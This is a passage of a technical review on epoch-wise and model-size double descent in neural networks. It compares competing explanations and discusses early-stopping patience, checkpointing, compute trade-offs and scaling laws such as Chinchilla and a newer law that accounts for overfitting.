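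Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They studied a linear "student" model that learns from examples labelled by a linear "teacher". The student sees the teacher's inputs after a transformation that stretches some directions more than others, and it learns the stretched directions faster. For very large models, they reduced the whole course of training to two numbers:

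test error = ½(1 + *Q* − 2*R*)

*R* measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, and *Q* measures how large the student's weights have become, after allowing for the stretching. At first, the student learns the fast features, so *R* rises and the error falls. As it overfits them, *Q* grows and the error rises. Later, the student learns the slow features, so *R* rises again and the error falls again. When Pezeshki and colleagues stretched one group of directions 100,000 times as much as the other, the student in effect never learned the slow group, and its error followed only the ordinary U-shaped curve.

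Pezeshki and colleagues compared this linear model with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, averaging over 50 random starts. They varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With little weight decay, the network's error fell, rose and fell again. With a moderate amount, the error fell and then rose, and with a large amount the network did not overfit. The linear model showed the same three patterns. They reason that slow features need large weights, so the penalty prevents the model from learning them.

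The match is qualitative, and it doesn't favour one account over the other. Weight decay also makes wrong labels harder to fit and so lowers effective complexity, which means the complexity account would predict the same three patterns. Pezeshki and colleagues did not identify which features of the photographs ResNet-18 learned quickly or slowly.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, also attribute the effect to features learned at different times. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, Stephenson and Lee's model adds noise only to the fast features. The fast features then produce the U-shaped part of the error curve, while the slow ones have no noise to fit.

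In these linear models, the spread of each feature sets how fast it is learned, but adding a layer changes this. Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, derived how a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear steps between them learns. Its speed in learning a direction depends on the variance of the inputs in that direction and on how strongly the inputs and outputs vary together there. When the two layers start out balanced, only the second quantity matters. Rescaling the inputs to have the same variance may therefore not solve the problem, because the network would still learn strong relationships before weak ones.

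Olmin and Lindsten also note that a model's error can fall twice during training even if the model has no more weights than training examples. They cite Baldi and Chauvin, who observed the pattern in 1991, long before it was called double descent.

### Following clean and wrong labels separately

An ordinary loss curve can't show whether a network is learning from the correct labels or memorising the wrong ones. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) separated the two in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained three fully connected networks, with three, five and seven layers of weights. The runs were unusually long, at 100,000 epochs for the largest network and a million for the others.

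For about the first 100 epochs, the largest network fitted only the images with correct labels. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong labels, and test loss rose. Test loss then fell again while the network continued to fit the wrong labels well, so the second descent didn't come from forgetting them.

The two smaller networks eventually fit both groups of images about as closely as the largest one did, but neither had a second descent. This counts against a simple version of the complexity account, in which fitting the whole training set brings the error down again. The result is still compatible with the broader account, which doesn't specify how far past the threshold a network must go.

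Kubo and colleagues say their three networks correspond to the small, medium and large cases of Nakkiran and colleagues, but the match is poor. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, narrow networks improved throughout training and medium ones overfitted. In Kubo and colleagues' experiments, the smallest network overfitted, and the test loss of the middle one never rose.

Kubo and colleagues studied how a network can fit wrong labels and still predict well. They compared its internal activity for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class, such as frogs labelled "frog" and frogs labelled as something else. In the two larger networks, the activity for the two groups grew steadily less alike, especially in the layers near the output. Correctly classified test images produced activity like that of the correctly labelled training images. The researchers suggest that the network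 processes the two groups along different internal paths, which lets it memorise the wrong labels without disturbing the general rule.

This separation can't fully explain the second descent, because the five-layer network separated the groups about as well as the seven-layer one and had no second descent. Kubo and colleagues also found that, around the time of the second descent, a single unit in the second layer of the largest network became far more active than the rest. Its activity varied with what the image showed and hardly at all with the label. They propose that such units compress the general pattern into a small part of the network and leave the rest free to memorise noise. The evidence is mainly that the two events coincided, but similar units also appeared late in training in the smaller networks.

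In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) instead divided a network into its final layer and everything before it. At intervals during training with label noise, they fitted a new final layer to the network's current features and compared its accuracy with the network's. The new layer predicted the correct labels more accurately for both training and test images, so the features contained information that the network's own final layer was not using well. While test accuracy fell, the features also got worse, making images of different classes harder to separate. As test accuracy recovered, the wrong labels dominated the updates to the final layer.

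When Chou and colleagues removed the label noise, the second descent and these symptoms disappeared. They conclude that an unusual training recipe produced the effect in this example. Their measurements explain the fall in accuracy better than the recovery, because it isn't obvious why accuracy would improve while wrong labels are influencing the final layer.

### Second descents without added label noise

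Epoch-wise double descent can occur without added label noise, so it also concerns people with clean data. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, Vigl and Heinrich (2025) trained transformers on 40,000 simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, to estimate the jets' momentum. They did not deliberately corrupt the labels, but over runs of up to 4,000 epochs, the test loss of large models still fell, rose and fell again. The second minimum was higher than the first, so stopping at the first would have been the right choice.

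In a second task, their networks sorted simulated collisions into four types. There was no second descent with 800,000 collisions divided evenly among the types, but there was one with 7 million collisions in their natural, uneven proportions. Vigl and Heinrich suggest that the imbalance changes how quickly the network learns individual features, which would be an instance of the speed account. But the second dataset was also almost nine times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance. A cleaner test would compare balanced and unbalanced samples of the same size.

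The choice of metric can also affect whether a second descent appears. Urfin and colleagues cite work by Marion and Wu on diffusion models, in which a score comparing generated images with real ones descended twice during training, while the test loss did not.

### Where the two accounts predict different things

The two accounts are hard to tell apart when labels are noisy, because under both, error should peak at about the same time. A network can reach zero training error only by fitting the wrong labels, and fitting them also makes its fast-learning parts overfit.

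The complexity and speed accounts differ for models that never fit all their data. The complexity account ties the peak to the interpolation threshold, so a model that stays well short of it should have no peak. The speed account requires only noise and unequal learning speeds. The two-feature regression shows that a peak can in principle occur without reaching the threshold. It assumes far more examples than features, so the model can never fit them all, and by the same approximation, 44% of the total fall in training loss is still to come at the peak. However, when Nakkiran and colleagues changed the optimiser or learning rate for their networks, the peak moved with the threshold, as their complexity account predicts.

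The accounts also suggest different answers to which test examples improve during the second descent. If the network is repairing the damage done by wrong labels, it should regain many of the examples that it lost while the error was rising. If it is learning slow features, it should get new examples right. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, tracked individual test images to find out. For any epoch *e*, they calculated the share of test images that the network classified correctly then but wrongly at the end of training (*F*), and the share for which the reverse was true (*L*). The two are related to overall accuracy by a simple identity:

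final accuracy = accuracy at epoch *e* + *L* − *F*

In training with label noise, the network never relearned a large share of the images that it began to misclassify as error rose. Most of the improvement in the second descent came instead from images that it had previously got wrong. Stern and colleagues also found that, among the training images that still had a large loss at that stage, the ones the network was learning mostly had correct labels. They conclude that the network learns general but difficult patterns while it memorises noise. This is among the best evidence for the speed account in real networks, because it doesn't rely on a simplified model.

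They found the same kind of forgetting without added label noise. On ImageNet, three sizes of a modern image network reached similar accuracy, but the larger ones forgot a greater share of the test images during training. Overall accuracy didn't fall, because the networks learned to classify more images than they forgot. Networks may therefore often learn some examples while forgetting others, even when the error curve is smooth. A peak appears only if they temporarily forget more than they learn.

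In the regression models of the previous section, error peaks over model size because variance rises and then falls. In the formula of Heckel and Yilmaz, total variance rises throughout training and total bias falls throughout. When they measured both in their five-layer network, variance did rise throughout, but bias fell, rose and fell again, according to their main text and figure caption. (A sentence in their appendix swaps the two.) Neither version matches the pattern over model size, which supports their claim that the peaks over model size and over training time have different causes. However, neither version fully matches their formula.

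The complexity account better explains why narrow, medium and wide networks behave differently. Because the formula for *Uᵢ*(*t*) doesn't include network size, the speed account needs an added assumption to explain those results, such as that narrow networks can't fit much noise and medium ones can't learn the slow patterns.

How to read a rising validation curve depends on which account is right. If the complexity account is right, training error is a useful guide, because the peak has yet to come while training error is still well above zero, and a network that can't bring it close to zero won't have a second descent. If the speed account is right, a peak can occur at any level of training error. Training loss also falls in the same way whether the network is memorising noise or slowly learning something useful, so it can't show which will have the larger effect on validation error.

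## When a stopping rule picks the wrong moment

A patience rule was wrong to end a run only if test error would have fallen a second time, gone below its first minimum, and improved enough to be worth the extra compute. The second condition was not met in the particle-physics runs of Vigl and Heinrich, where test loss fell a second time but never got back to its first minimum.

### Noise in the fast directions

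In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee worked out when test error falls a second time during training by solving a linear model in which every feature has the same true variance. In a finite training set, some directions vary more than others by chance, and gradient descent learns those faster. They assumed that label noise affects only the directions with above-average variance. Under this assumption, the slow directions stay informative, so learning them late in training can only help.

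Let *x* be the variance of the training data in one direction, γ the step size, and *r* = (1 − γ*x*)ᵗ the fraction of that direction still to learn after *t* steps. With noise of strength *q*, a direction contributes this much to the test error:

- for *x* ≥ 1: *r*² + (*q*/*x*)(1 − *r*)²
- for *x* < 1: *r*²

The terms work as in the previous section's two-feature example, except that the slow directions have no noise to fit. The test error is the average over all directions, and it peaks if the model fits the noise in the fast directions well before it has learned much in the slow ones.

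A second descent requires a wide range of learning speeds, which depends on the ratio of features to examples. With equal numbers of each, *x* runs from 0 to 4. With ten times as many examples as features, it runs only from 0.47 to 1.73, so the model learns every direction at a similar speed. With ten times as many features as examples, every direction the model can learn has an *x* above 4.6, so there are no clean, slow directions to produce a second descent. The second descent therefore appears only when the numbers of features and examples are close.

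The model has four regimes:

| Second descent? | Lowest test error | Where it occurs | Effect of stopping at the first minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | End of training | Little noise | None, since error never rises |
| No | Early minimum | More noise, with features and examples far from equal in number | Correct |
| Yes | End of training | Moderate noise, with the numbers close | Stops too soon |
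| Yes | First minimum | Heavy noise, with the numbers close | Correct |

The change from the first regime to the third is abrupt. Error falls throughout training when noise is just below the critical level, but slightly more noise produces a small bump in the error curve. The bump creates an early minimum, and a rule that stops there misses all the later improvement.

These results depend on the noise assumption. If the noise affects all directions equally, this model never has a second descent. The two-feature example in the previous section still does, because its two speeds are much further apart. Stephenson and Lee support their assumption with an informal argument about random labels and leave finding the right noise model for deep networks to future work.

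### The test on image networks

Stephenson and Lee then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Nakkiran and colleagues' settings. They tried several widths, including 4, 32, 64 (the standard network) and 92, and label noise from 0 to 10%. For each combination they averaged ten runs, each with different starting weights and a different selection of wrong labels.

With the original labels, test error fell throughout training at every width. No width showed a second descent below 2.5% label noise, and widths 4 and 32 showed little or none at any noise level. In the two wider networks, a peak about as large as the random jitter in the curve appeared at 2.5% noise, and the effect was strong above that level.

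Training to the end gave the lowest test error with 2.5% to 5% noise at width 64, and with 2.5% to 7.5% noise at width 92. At 10%, both networks still had a second descent, but test error was lower at the first minimum. Simple early stopping therefore failed only at moderate noise levels, as the linear model predicts. This range was broader for the wider network, so a stopping rule that works for one network may fail on a larger version of it.

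They could not confirm the linear model's prediction that the second descent disappears once features far outnumber examples. It persisted in their widest networks, which they suggest may have been too small. Testing wider ones takes much more compute because the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

### Why the noise level is not enough

These percentages do not carry over to other settings. Nakkiran and colleagues found a case with 10% noise in which the second minimum was lower. In *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024), Ranjan, Garg and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images labeled by human annotators, whose mistakes are less random than artificial ones. As the share of wrong labels rose from about zero to 17% and then 40%, the test curves changed from a single descent to a double descent and then to a U. This order matches Stephenson and Lee's results, but classification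 error still descended twice at 40%.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, question whether heavy label noise requires early stopping. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled images and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. In small or shallow models, test error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the models memorised the cars. In larger, deeper networks it barely rose, and the best test error came after the network had fitted every random label. The same thing happened when they gave the random labels to cats and dogs instead. The larger, deeper networks belong in the first row of the table, although Stephenson and Lee's results would have suggested the last row for 20% random labels.

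Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also proved that this can happen in a kernel method, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. The linear part of that measure, with strength μ₁, learns the rule that the correct labels share. The rest, with strength μ⋆, provides the capacity to memorise individual labels. If a share ε of the labels is random, early stopping helps only when

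μ₁/μ⋆ > 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The threshold falls from 1.03 with 10% random labels to 0.83 with 20%, so more noise makes early stopping necessary for more kernels. The threshold does not depend on the number of training examples. For a kernel with a ratio of 0.73, training to the end is best until 26% of the labels are random (or about 13% are wrong, since half of random labels are right by chance when there are two classes). Beyond that point, stopping at the ideal moment lowers test error by a few tenths of a percentage point. How deep networks come to behave like the favourable kernels is still an open question.

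### Two ways to remove the second descent

If slow but informative features cause the second descent, removing them should eliminate it. When Stephenson and Lee kept only the 100 largest of the training images' 3,072 principal components, the patterns along which the images vary most, the second descent disappeared. (Their text gives the label noise as 10%, but the figure caption gives 20%.) The network could still fit the filtered images, so a failure to reach the interpolation threshold does not explain the disappearance.

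Accuracy also fell, as expected if the discarded patterns were informative. But the test images kept all their components, so part of the drop may come from testing the network on images unlike those it trained on.

Their other method changes only the last layer. They trained ResNet-18 normally for *t* epochs, then replaced the last layer's weights with the values they would eventually reach if only that layer kept training. With the earlier layers fixed, the problem is close to linear regression, so a formula gives these values directly, though it is exact only for a simplified version of the loss. This removed the second descent at label noise levels from 0 to 40%. Test error was also lower than in ordinary training with noisy labels, and about the same with clean labels. Heckel and Yilmaz had removed the second descent by slowing the last layer's training instead.

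Stephenson and Lee consider this a counterexample to the effective-complexity hypothesis. As *t* increases, the modified procedure can fit more examples, eventually more than the training set contains, yet its test error never peaks. They add that the hypothesis implies a second descent at every noise level, but they found none below 2.5% noise.

Both objections count against the idea that crossing the threshold is enough to cause a peak. They do not refute the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, who claimed only that error may rise near the threshold.

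### How much patience is enough

Waiting longer can help, but the wait can be very long. For the largest network that Kubo and colleagues trained, a rule would have needed a patience of roughly 6,900 epochs just to reach the turning point, and for their smallest, waiting would not have helped. A very low learning rate lengthened these runs.

Short patience can reduce final accuracy in runs of ordinary length too. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, compared a patience of ten epochs with training for a fixed 100 to 150 epochs, on ten noisy image datasets with six loss functions each. Stopping early still gave the better final accuracy in 75% of cases. On handwritten digits with the usual logarithmic loss, it raised accuracy from 34% to 88%.

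On a version of CIFAR-10 with wrong labels concentrated in certain classes, however, training for the full run beat early stopping with all six loss functions, by 0.2 to 9.9 percentage points. It also did better when the validation labels were clean. These gains need not come from a second descent, since a rule with short patience also stops when a slow, uneven improvement pauses. But Toner and Storkey warn that at around 5% noise, the later peak in accuracy can be higher than the first, and they advise using a suitably long patience.

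No finite patience can rule out a later fall in error, because a slow enough feature could outlast it. If the slow feature in the two-feature example took 100 times as long to learn but mattered just as much, the second minimum would move from about step 1,050 to about step 105,000. The patience needed to see the error drop below its first minimum would rise from 65 steps to more than 6,600.

In *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021), Dubost, Hong and colleagues trained their networks for much longer than seemed necessary, but still could not rule out that a rising error was the start of a double descent.

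For models that are linear in their weights, *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* derives a formula for the loss after infinitely long training, so that loss can be calculated without waiting. The loss curve may still have other minima earlier in training, and for deep networks such a formula exists only for the last layer.

### Saving checkpoints and cleaning labels

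Saving the best checkpoint removes most of the risk of continuing to train. If the error rises and stays high, the user can restore the saved weights and has lost only compute. A saved checkpoint would have let the user undo the drop in accuracy from 88% to 34% on handwritten digits.

The choice of checkpoint depends on the validation set, but wrong labels there matter less than one might expect. Suppose that there are *c* classes, that a share η of the labels is wrong, and that every kind of mistake is equally likely. Then

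measured error = true error × (1 − *c*η/(*c* − 1)) + η

As long as η is below (*c* − 1)/*c*, which is 90% for ten classes, measured error rises and falls with true error, so both are lowest at the same epoch. Toner and Storkey found that stopping on noisy validation labels did about as well as stopping on clean ones in 93% of their settings, including many with other kinds of noise, where the formula does not apply. There is therefore little reason to clean validation labels just to decide when to stop.

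Cleaning the training labels helps more, since Stephenson and Lee saw no second descent below 2.5% noise. However, partial cleaning, from 10% to 5% noise, would have moved the best stopping point for their wide networks from the first minimum to the end of training. The cleaner data should still produce a better network, but a rule that stops at the first minimum might now end the run too soon.

Dubost and colleagues propose that a second descent requires label noise in both the training and validation sets. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes from ships, with 300 training images and 10% label noise, and found a second descent only when both sets were noisy. It disappeared when they used 3,000 training images. Noisy validation labels cannot be a general requirement, because Kubo and colleagues saw a second descent on correctly labelled test images.

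Their medical example is a better guide to practice. They trained a separate network for each of nine epilepsy patients to forecast seizures from brain recordings, a task with inherently uncertain labels. Validation loss descended twice for six patients, fell smoothly for one and diverged for two.

In some of these runs the first minimum was lower than the second. Dubost and colleagues recommend ignoring the first, because they think the network had probably only memorised its training data at that stage. But both minima come from the same small validation set, so without a separate test set there is no good reason to trust one measurement over the other.

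They also found that infrequent checks can hide a peak. In two runs with the same settings, the peak was visible with checks every epoch but not every 30 epochs. Infrequent checks make a patience rule more tolerant, because patience is measured in checks rather than epochs, but they also leave fewer checkpoints to choose from.

Averaging the weights from successive epochs gives a steadier curve for deciding when to stop. Ranjan and colleagues found that averaging flattened the peak and removed much of the jitter. With 40% of the labels wrong, single networks had their lowest error at about epoch 5, while a combination of eight networks, each with its weights averaged over time, had its lowest error at about epoch 60.

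They also found that the network changed its predictions from one epoch to the next about twice as often for wrongly labelled training images as for correctly labelled ones. Averaging probably helps by cancelling some of the wrong labels' influence. The averaged network takes little compute to evaluate at each check, and a user who plans to deploy it should base the stopping decision on its error.

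### Stopping without a validation set

When data are scarce, a user may not want to hold any back for validation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, propose a measure that needs only training data. At a given epoch, they calculate how the network would change after one update on each of several random batches of training examples. They then compare the outputs *f* that these slightly different networks give for the same input:

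optimisation variance = average of ‖*f* − mean *f*‖² ÷ average of ‖*f*‖²

A high value means that the network's outputs depend heavily on which batch comes next. Dividing by the size of the outputs makes values from different epochs comparable. Zhang and colleagues averaged the result over 1,000 training images and found that it generally moved in the opposite direction to test accuracy.

The idea came from an experiment in which researchers trained networks on random halves of the same data, with 20% label noise. The disagreement between the networks' predicted classes rose and fell almost exactly with test error. The researchers could not explain why the disagreement shrinks late in training.

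To turn the measure into a stopping rule, they smoothed it over ten epochs and applied a patience of ten. They compared this rule with one that applied the same patience directly to test accuracy, using two families of image networks on three datasets, with 10% and 20% label noise and several optimiser settings. The two rules usually stopped at similar epochs, and their test errors were always close.

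Optimisation variance could therefore replace a validation set, but it does not solve the problem of how long to wait before stopping. Zhang and colleagues judged it against another patience rule, so the match does not show that it can find a later, lower minimum. Like validation loss, it measures the network's current state, not what the network will learn later. It also failed to show a clear double descent in some cases and did not reliably rank different architectures.

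### Weighing the gain against the compute

Because waiting can never settle the matter, the decision to continue is a choice between an expected gain and a known cost. If the best checkpoint is safe, continuing is worthwhile when

*p* × *g* × *V* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the error will fall below its earlier minimum during the extra training, *g* is the expected improvement if it does, *V* is the value of each unit of improvement, and *C* is the cost of the compute.

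The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 300 more hours of computing cost $600, that a second descent would cut the error by 1.5 percentage points, and that each point is worth $1,000. A second descent would then be worth $1,500, so continuing is profitable on average if the probability of a second descent is above 40%. For a wide network with 5% label noise, a team might estimate that probability at 60%, which gives an expected profit of $300. With 10% noise, it might estimate 10%, which gives an expected loss of $450.

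The team can also buy the time in stages. Suppose that after 100 hours, the error has begun to fall in every run that will succeed and in no other run. The team then pays $200 for the first 100 hours, and the other $400 only if the error is falling. At that point, success is worth $1,500 minus $400, or $1,100, so the first 100 hours are worth buying if the probability of success is above 18%. Real curves predict success less reliably, so the true break-even probability would be higher.

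Even when nobody can estimate *p*, *g* has an upper limit. With ten classes, 5% label noise and a measured validation error of 12%, the formula for noisy validation labels gives a true error of about 7.4%, so further training can reduce it by at most 7.4 percentage points. If even that reduction would not justify the compute, the run should stop.

The comparison should also include ways to get the same improvement with less compute. In Stephenson and Lee's noisy runs, solving for the last layer's weights gave a lower error than waiting for the second descent. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model, whenever early stopping helps, training to the end with a well-chosen penalty on complexity gives a lower error than stopping at the ideal moment.

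The best evidence about *p* comes from a long run of the same kind. A team that retrains a similar network every week can let one run go far past its first minimum and use the result to set the patience for later runs. A team planning a single expensive run has no such history, and small trial networks are a poor substitute. In Stephenson and Lee's experiments, a width-32 trial would have shown little or no second descent at noise levels where the width-64 network did best at the end of training.

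## Whether the peak misleads choices of model size and data

If test error peaks within the range of sizes developers are considering, trials on small models can lead them to choose the wrong size, just as a temporary rise in validation loss can cause a patience rule to stop training too early. How often this happens depends on how developers train the models they compare.

### A comparison that ends on the rising side

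The table shows the excess risk at each model size for a regression problem with 100 training examples, where the answer depends equally on 200 independent features. As in the earlier regression table, the signal has strength 5 and the noise has variance 1. When a model uses only some of the features, the signal in the others acts as extra noise. The values come from the large-sample formulas of Hastie and colleagues. The middle column is for the smallest-norm fit, and the last column is for a fit with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, set to its best strength for each size.

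| Features used | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| 80 | 19.0 | 4.4 |
| 120 | 17.5 | 4.0 |
| 150 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The model with all 200 features has a lower error than the models with 20, 50 or 80. But a developer who tries only those three smaller sizes, without a penalty, sees the error more than triple and concludes that small models are best. A developer who tries only 20 and 200 features correctly picks the larger model but doesn't learn that there is a peak.

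Extrapolating from errors measured past the peak can also mislead. Between 120 and 150 features, the error falls by 60%, mostly because the model is getting further from the threshold. A power law fitted to those two points predicts an excess risk of 2.1 at 200 features, but the true value is 3.5.

### Comparing each size at its best

With the best penalty, the peak disappears and every added feature helps. Near the threshold, the smallest-norm fit magnifies noise because it divides by tiny singular values σ. A penalty of strength *k* changes the multiplier from 1/σ to σ/(σ² + *k*). With σ = 0.1 and *k* = 1, the multiplier falls from 10 to about 0.1.

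The penalty also removes the cases where more data hurts. With the best penalty, the excess risk of the 200-feature model falls steadily, from 3.1 with 100 examples to 2.0 with 180 and 0.7 with 400. Theorists have proved that a well-tuned penalty gives this steady improvement in certain regression models with equally scaled features, whether the model or the sample grows. Experiments suggest that such a penalty can also reduce double descent in neural networks.

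Stopping early works in a similar way, because gradient descent learns the directions with small singular values last. In the translation experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, the peak over model size vanished when they evaluated each transformer at its best point in training, and more data always helped. The peak also vanished for five-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise. This is consistent with their hypothesis, since a run that ends early may never fit the training data closely enough to reach the threshold.

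They found one exception. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 still showed a peak over model size even when each network was evaluated at its best epoch. The labels had no added noise, so this experiment is closer to ordinary practice than most settings in which double descent is strongest. Nakkiran and colleagues do not explain the peak, and they call the behaviour of double descent under optimal early stopping an important open question.

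Optimal stopping is also hard to achieve, because it requires choosing the best epoch after seeing the whole curve. With moderate label noise, a stopping rule with short patience would have stopped Stephenson and Lee's wide networks at their first minimum and made them look worse than they were. Early stopping can therefore introduce a new bias against large models while removing another.

Regularisation also has to be tuned. Nakkiran and colleagues report both kinds of double descent for convolutional networks trained with weight decay, so a fixed amount of weight decay does not guarantee a smooth curve. When they varied the weight decay in a fixed network, the results looked much like those for model size. A developer can therefore reach the peak by changing the weight decay alone.

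Still, the main finding of Nakkiran and colleagues, according to their summary for OpenAI, is that double descent appears in many modern networks trained without early stopping or regularisation. Even in these networks the peak can be faint or missing, which *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* attributes to the optimisation process. That would make sense if some training procedures never bring the network close to fitting its data.

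### An early exchange about what the peak means

Researchers raised the early-stopping objection almost as soon as the deep-network results appeared. Two weeks after Nakkiran and colleagues released their paper, Evan Hubinger argued in *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that double descent shows how larger models can be simpler than smaller ones.

Hubinger's argument concerns models that have already reached zero training error. A larger one cannot do better by fitting the training data more closely, so if it generalises better, training must have led it to a better solution among the many that fit. He thinks that the inductive bias of gradient descent, meaning its tendency towards some solutions over others, roughly favours simplicity, and concludes that the larger model must be the simpler one. He considered this relevant to AI safety because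 he expects simplicity to affect whether a network learns to carry out optimisation of its own.

A commenter called samsamoa, whose profile lists OpenAI as an affiliation, replied that double descent appears only if people train far longer than necessary. samsamoa said that "we" use early stopping in all realistic settings, and that with it, performance always improves with more data and bigger models. Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the rise, but argued more broadly that bigger models are better both because they can fit larger datasets and because they have better inductive biases. samsamoa still objected to the idea of a sharp change from one advantage to the other, since both might improve performance smoothly across all sizes.

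On the practical question, samsamoa was mostly right, although "always" is too strong given the CIFAR-100 result. Hubinger's point depends on what "simple" means, not on whether a peak is visible. Another commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* noted that a smooth function can need a longer description than one with abrupt jumps. Better performance on new data does not show which kind of simplicity, smoothness or a short description, the larger model has.

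A commenter in the thread also asked whether double descent would occur if one averaged the predictions of all plausible models instead of using the single model that training finds. Cheng and Spiegel partly answered this in 2026 with experiments on small image networks, in which an approximate average of this kind had no pronounced peak.

### Practical relevance and scientific value

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) take samsamoa's objection further in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They argue that double descent has little direct relevance to real applications because early stopping and other regularisation should prevent it, and they suggest that this may be why it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers. They add that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models, so plotting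 against it could make an ordinary trade-off look strange.

They still think the effect is worth studying as a test of broader theories. Their examples of useful results include Heckel and Yilmaz's separate step sizes for different layers, and Adlam and Pennington's more detailed account of bias and variance. They oppose work that explains the peak in isolation, which they compare to solving a puzzle.

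The case for dismissing the peak is stronger for choosing a model size than for deciding when to stop. Using early stopping to avoid the peak still requires stopping at the right time, which a second descent during training can make harder. The absence of peaks in language-model studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those studies mostly trained on each example only once, which by itself keeps models away from the interpolation threshold, where the peak occurs.

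### The Chinchilla formula and one-pass training

The best-known scaling law for language models has no room for a peak. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to their training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens seen in training. *E* is the loss of an ideal model, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the second term to 46% of its previous value, and multiplying the amount of data by ten reduces the third to 52%.

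Both terms in the formula can only fall as the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*, increase. For a given amount of data, the formula therefore always predicts a lower loss for a larger model. Compute, which is roughly 6*ND* operations, limits model size. Minimising the loss for a fixed compute budget gives the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla followed.

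A formula without a peak suits one-pass training, in which the model sees each passage about once. The loss on each batch is measured before the model learns from it, so training loss stays close to validation loss and cannot approach zero, since even an ideal model has a loss of *E*. To fit the training data almost perfectly, the model would have to memorise unpredictable details, and one pass gives it little opportunity to do so.

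Training on more data also helps keep models away from the peak. In the regression formulas, a model with 20 examples per feature is far to the left of the peak, where variance adds only about 5% of *s*² to the error. Many recent language models are even further from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run.

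Token counts alone cannot explain the absence of a peak, however. The earlier models GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter, which would put them at or near the threshold if language models behaved like the regression example. Training in one pass is a more important protection, because the model does not come close to fitting its data. This protection weakens when developers run short of new text and repeat what they have.

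The best-known mistake about language-model size was in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 analysis, which favoured models that were too large. A comparison that ends on the rising side of a peak has the opposite effect and favours small models. The mistake also had a different cause. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from early stages of training, before the models had converged, which biased the results towards large models with too few training steps.

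The smooth Chinchilla formula can also mislead developers where there is no peak. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs with more compute than the runs used to fit it, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### A scaling law with overfitting

When developers repeat data, a scaling law needs to distinguish new examples from old ones. The Chinchilla formula uses one number, *D*, for both. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate them:

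*L* = *E* + (*L*₀ − *E*) × *h*/(1 + *h*)

*h* = *a*/*N*ᵅ + *b*/*T*ᵝ + *cN*ᵞ/*D*ᵟ

*E* is again the lowest loss that any model could reach. *L*₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, such as ln 32,000, or about 10.4, for one that gives equal probability to 32,000 possible tokens. The quantity *h* measures how far the model is from ideal, and it has three parts:

- *a*/*N*ᵅ is undercapacity, the cost of having too few parameters.
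- *b*/*T*ᵝ is undertraining. *T* counts every example the model processes, including repeats, so this term falls with each extra epoch.
- *cN*ᵞ/*D*ᵟ is overfitting. *D* counts only unique examples, so this term rises with model size and falls with new data, but repeating old data leaves it unchanged.

The fraction *h*/(1 + *h*) keeps the loss between *E* and *L*₀. If *h* is 0.1, the loss is 9% of the way from *E* to *L*₀, and if *h* is 1, it is halfway. When *h* is small and every example is new, the law behaves much like the Chinchilla formula.

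For a fixed dataset and unlimited training, undercapacity falls with size while overfitting rises, so the loss has a single minimum. Setting the derivative of *h* to zero gives the best number of parameters:

*N*\* = (α*aD*ᵟ/(γ*c*))^(1/(α + γ))

In Bryant and Liu's experiment on handwritten digits, the best model size with 60,000 training images was about 250,000 parameters. In the formula, *N*\* grows with the dataset, so a model size that overfits a small dataset may be right for a larger one.

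They tested the law on nine sets of training runs. Four were their own, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100, a physics simulation and short stories, and five came from published studies of language models. They ran two tests on each set, holding out the runs with the most compute in one and those with the most unique data in the other. In each test they fitted the law to the remaining runs and predicted the held-out losses. The law had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 comparisons. On the original Chinchilla runs with the most compute held out, its typical error was about 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. The exceptions were the test on the short-story runs with the most compute and the test on the digit runs with the most unique data.

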